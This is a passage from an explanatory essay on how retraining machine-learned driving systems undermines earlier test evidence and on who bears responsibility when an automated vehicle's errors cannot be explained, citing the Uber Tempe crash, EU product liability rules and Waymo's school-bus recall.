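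When engineers change ordinary code, they can find which other parts use it and repeat the relevant tests. Zietsman describes a similar rule in DO-330, the companion standard for software tools. A changed tool needs requalification, and an impact analysis establishes which earlier evidence still holds.

Retraining rarely allows such an analysis. Suppose that a model h with parameters θ gives a wrong answer for an input x₀. One training step changes the parameters to

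θ − η∇L(x₀)

where ∇L(x₀) shows how the error at x₀ depends on each parameter, and η is the size of the step. The output for any other input x then changes by approximately

−η ∇h(x) · ∇L(x₀)

where ∇h(x) shows how the output at x depends on each parameter. The change is zero only if the two inputs depend on different parameters or the effects happen to cancel. In a large network, most inputs share a great many parameters.

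The two-unit network from earlier, max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1), gave −3 at x = 5, where the permitted range was 0 to 1. Changing the 2 to 1.25 raises that output to 0, but it also changes the output for every other x above 1, so all the earlier test results above 1 are out of date. At x = 2, the output goes from 0 to 0.75, which is still permitted but may no longer be correct. At x = 6, the output is still negative.

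A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still make new ones. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and after retraining it misses 80. It may have learned to detect 20 more people, or it may now detect 60 people it used to miss and miss 40 it used to detect. Sijie Yan and colleagues named such new errors "negative flips" in 2021 and developed training methods that reduce them but don't eliminate them.

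Developers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and inspect every difference. This check is useful, but it covers only the situations in the recordings.

Engineers therefore have good reason to put a repair outside the model if they can. A new rule for stopped buses is easier to review than a new set of weights, although the August release shows that a change elsewhere can still disrupt an unchanged rule. Restricting where the system operates is even easier to check. Waymo did this for two other faults in 2026 while it was still developing the full repairs. According to NHTSA (2026), the company tightened its weather limits after finding that cars might drive into floodwater, and restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones.

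### Responsibility when nobody can name the cause

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and driver supervision, and Arizona's oversight. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, as Streetsblog California's *Uber's software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019) reported. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

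Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term fits only partly, because the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person to do it. The remote assistant who answered "No" could end up in a similar position.

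Civil law can handle an unexplained failure better than criminal law can. In many American states, an injured person can ask a court to infer a defect from the malfunction itself, if other causes are unlikely. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A victim may then be compensated even if no engineer can explain what the model did.

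Criminal and professional responsibility usually depend on a decision someone made. With traced software, an investigator may find the person who approved a faulty requirement. With a learned model, the recorded decisions cover which data to use, what error rate to accept and when to put the model into service. The people who made those decisions should answer for them even if nobody can explain the particular error, because they released the model knowing that some of its errors would be unexplainable.

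Compensation does not settle whether the system may keep running. In March 2019, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX before investigators had established the cause, and Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe to return to service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and that the company declined because it considered its repairs sufficient. The cars kept operating, and the burden of showing that the repairs had not worked fell largely on school officials and federal investigators.
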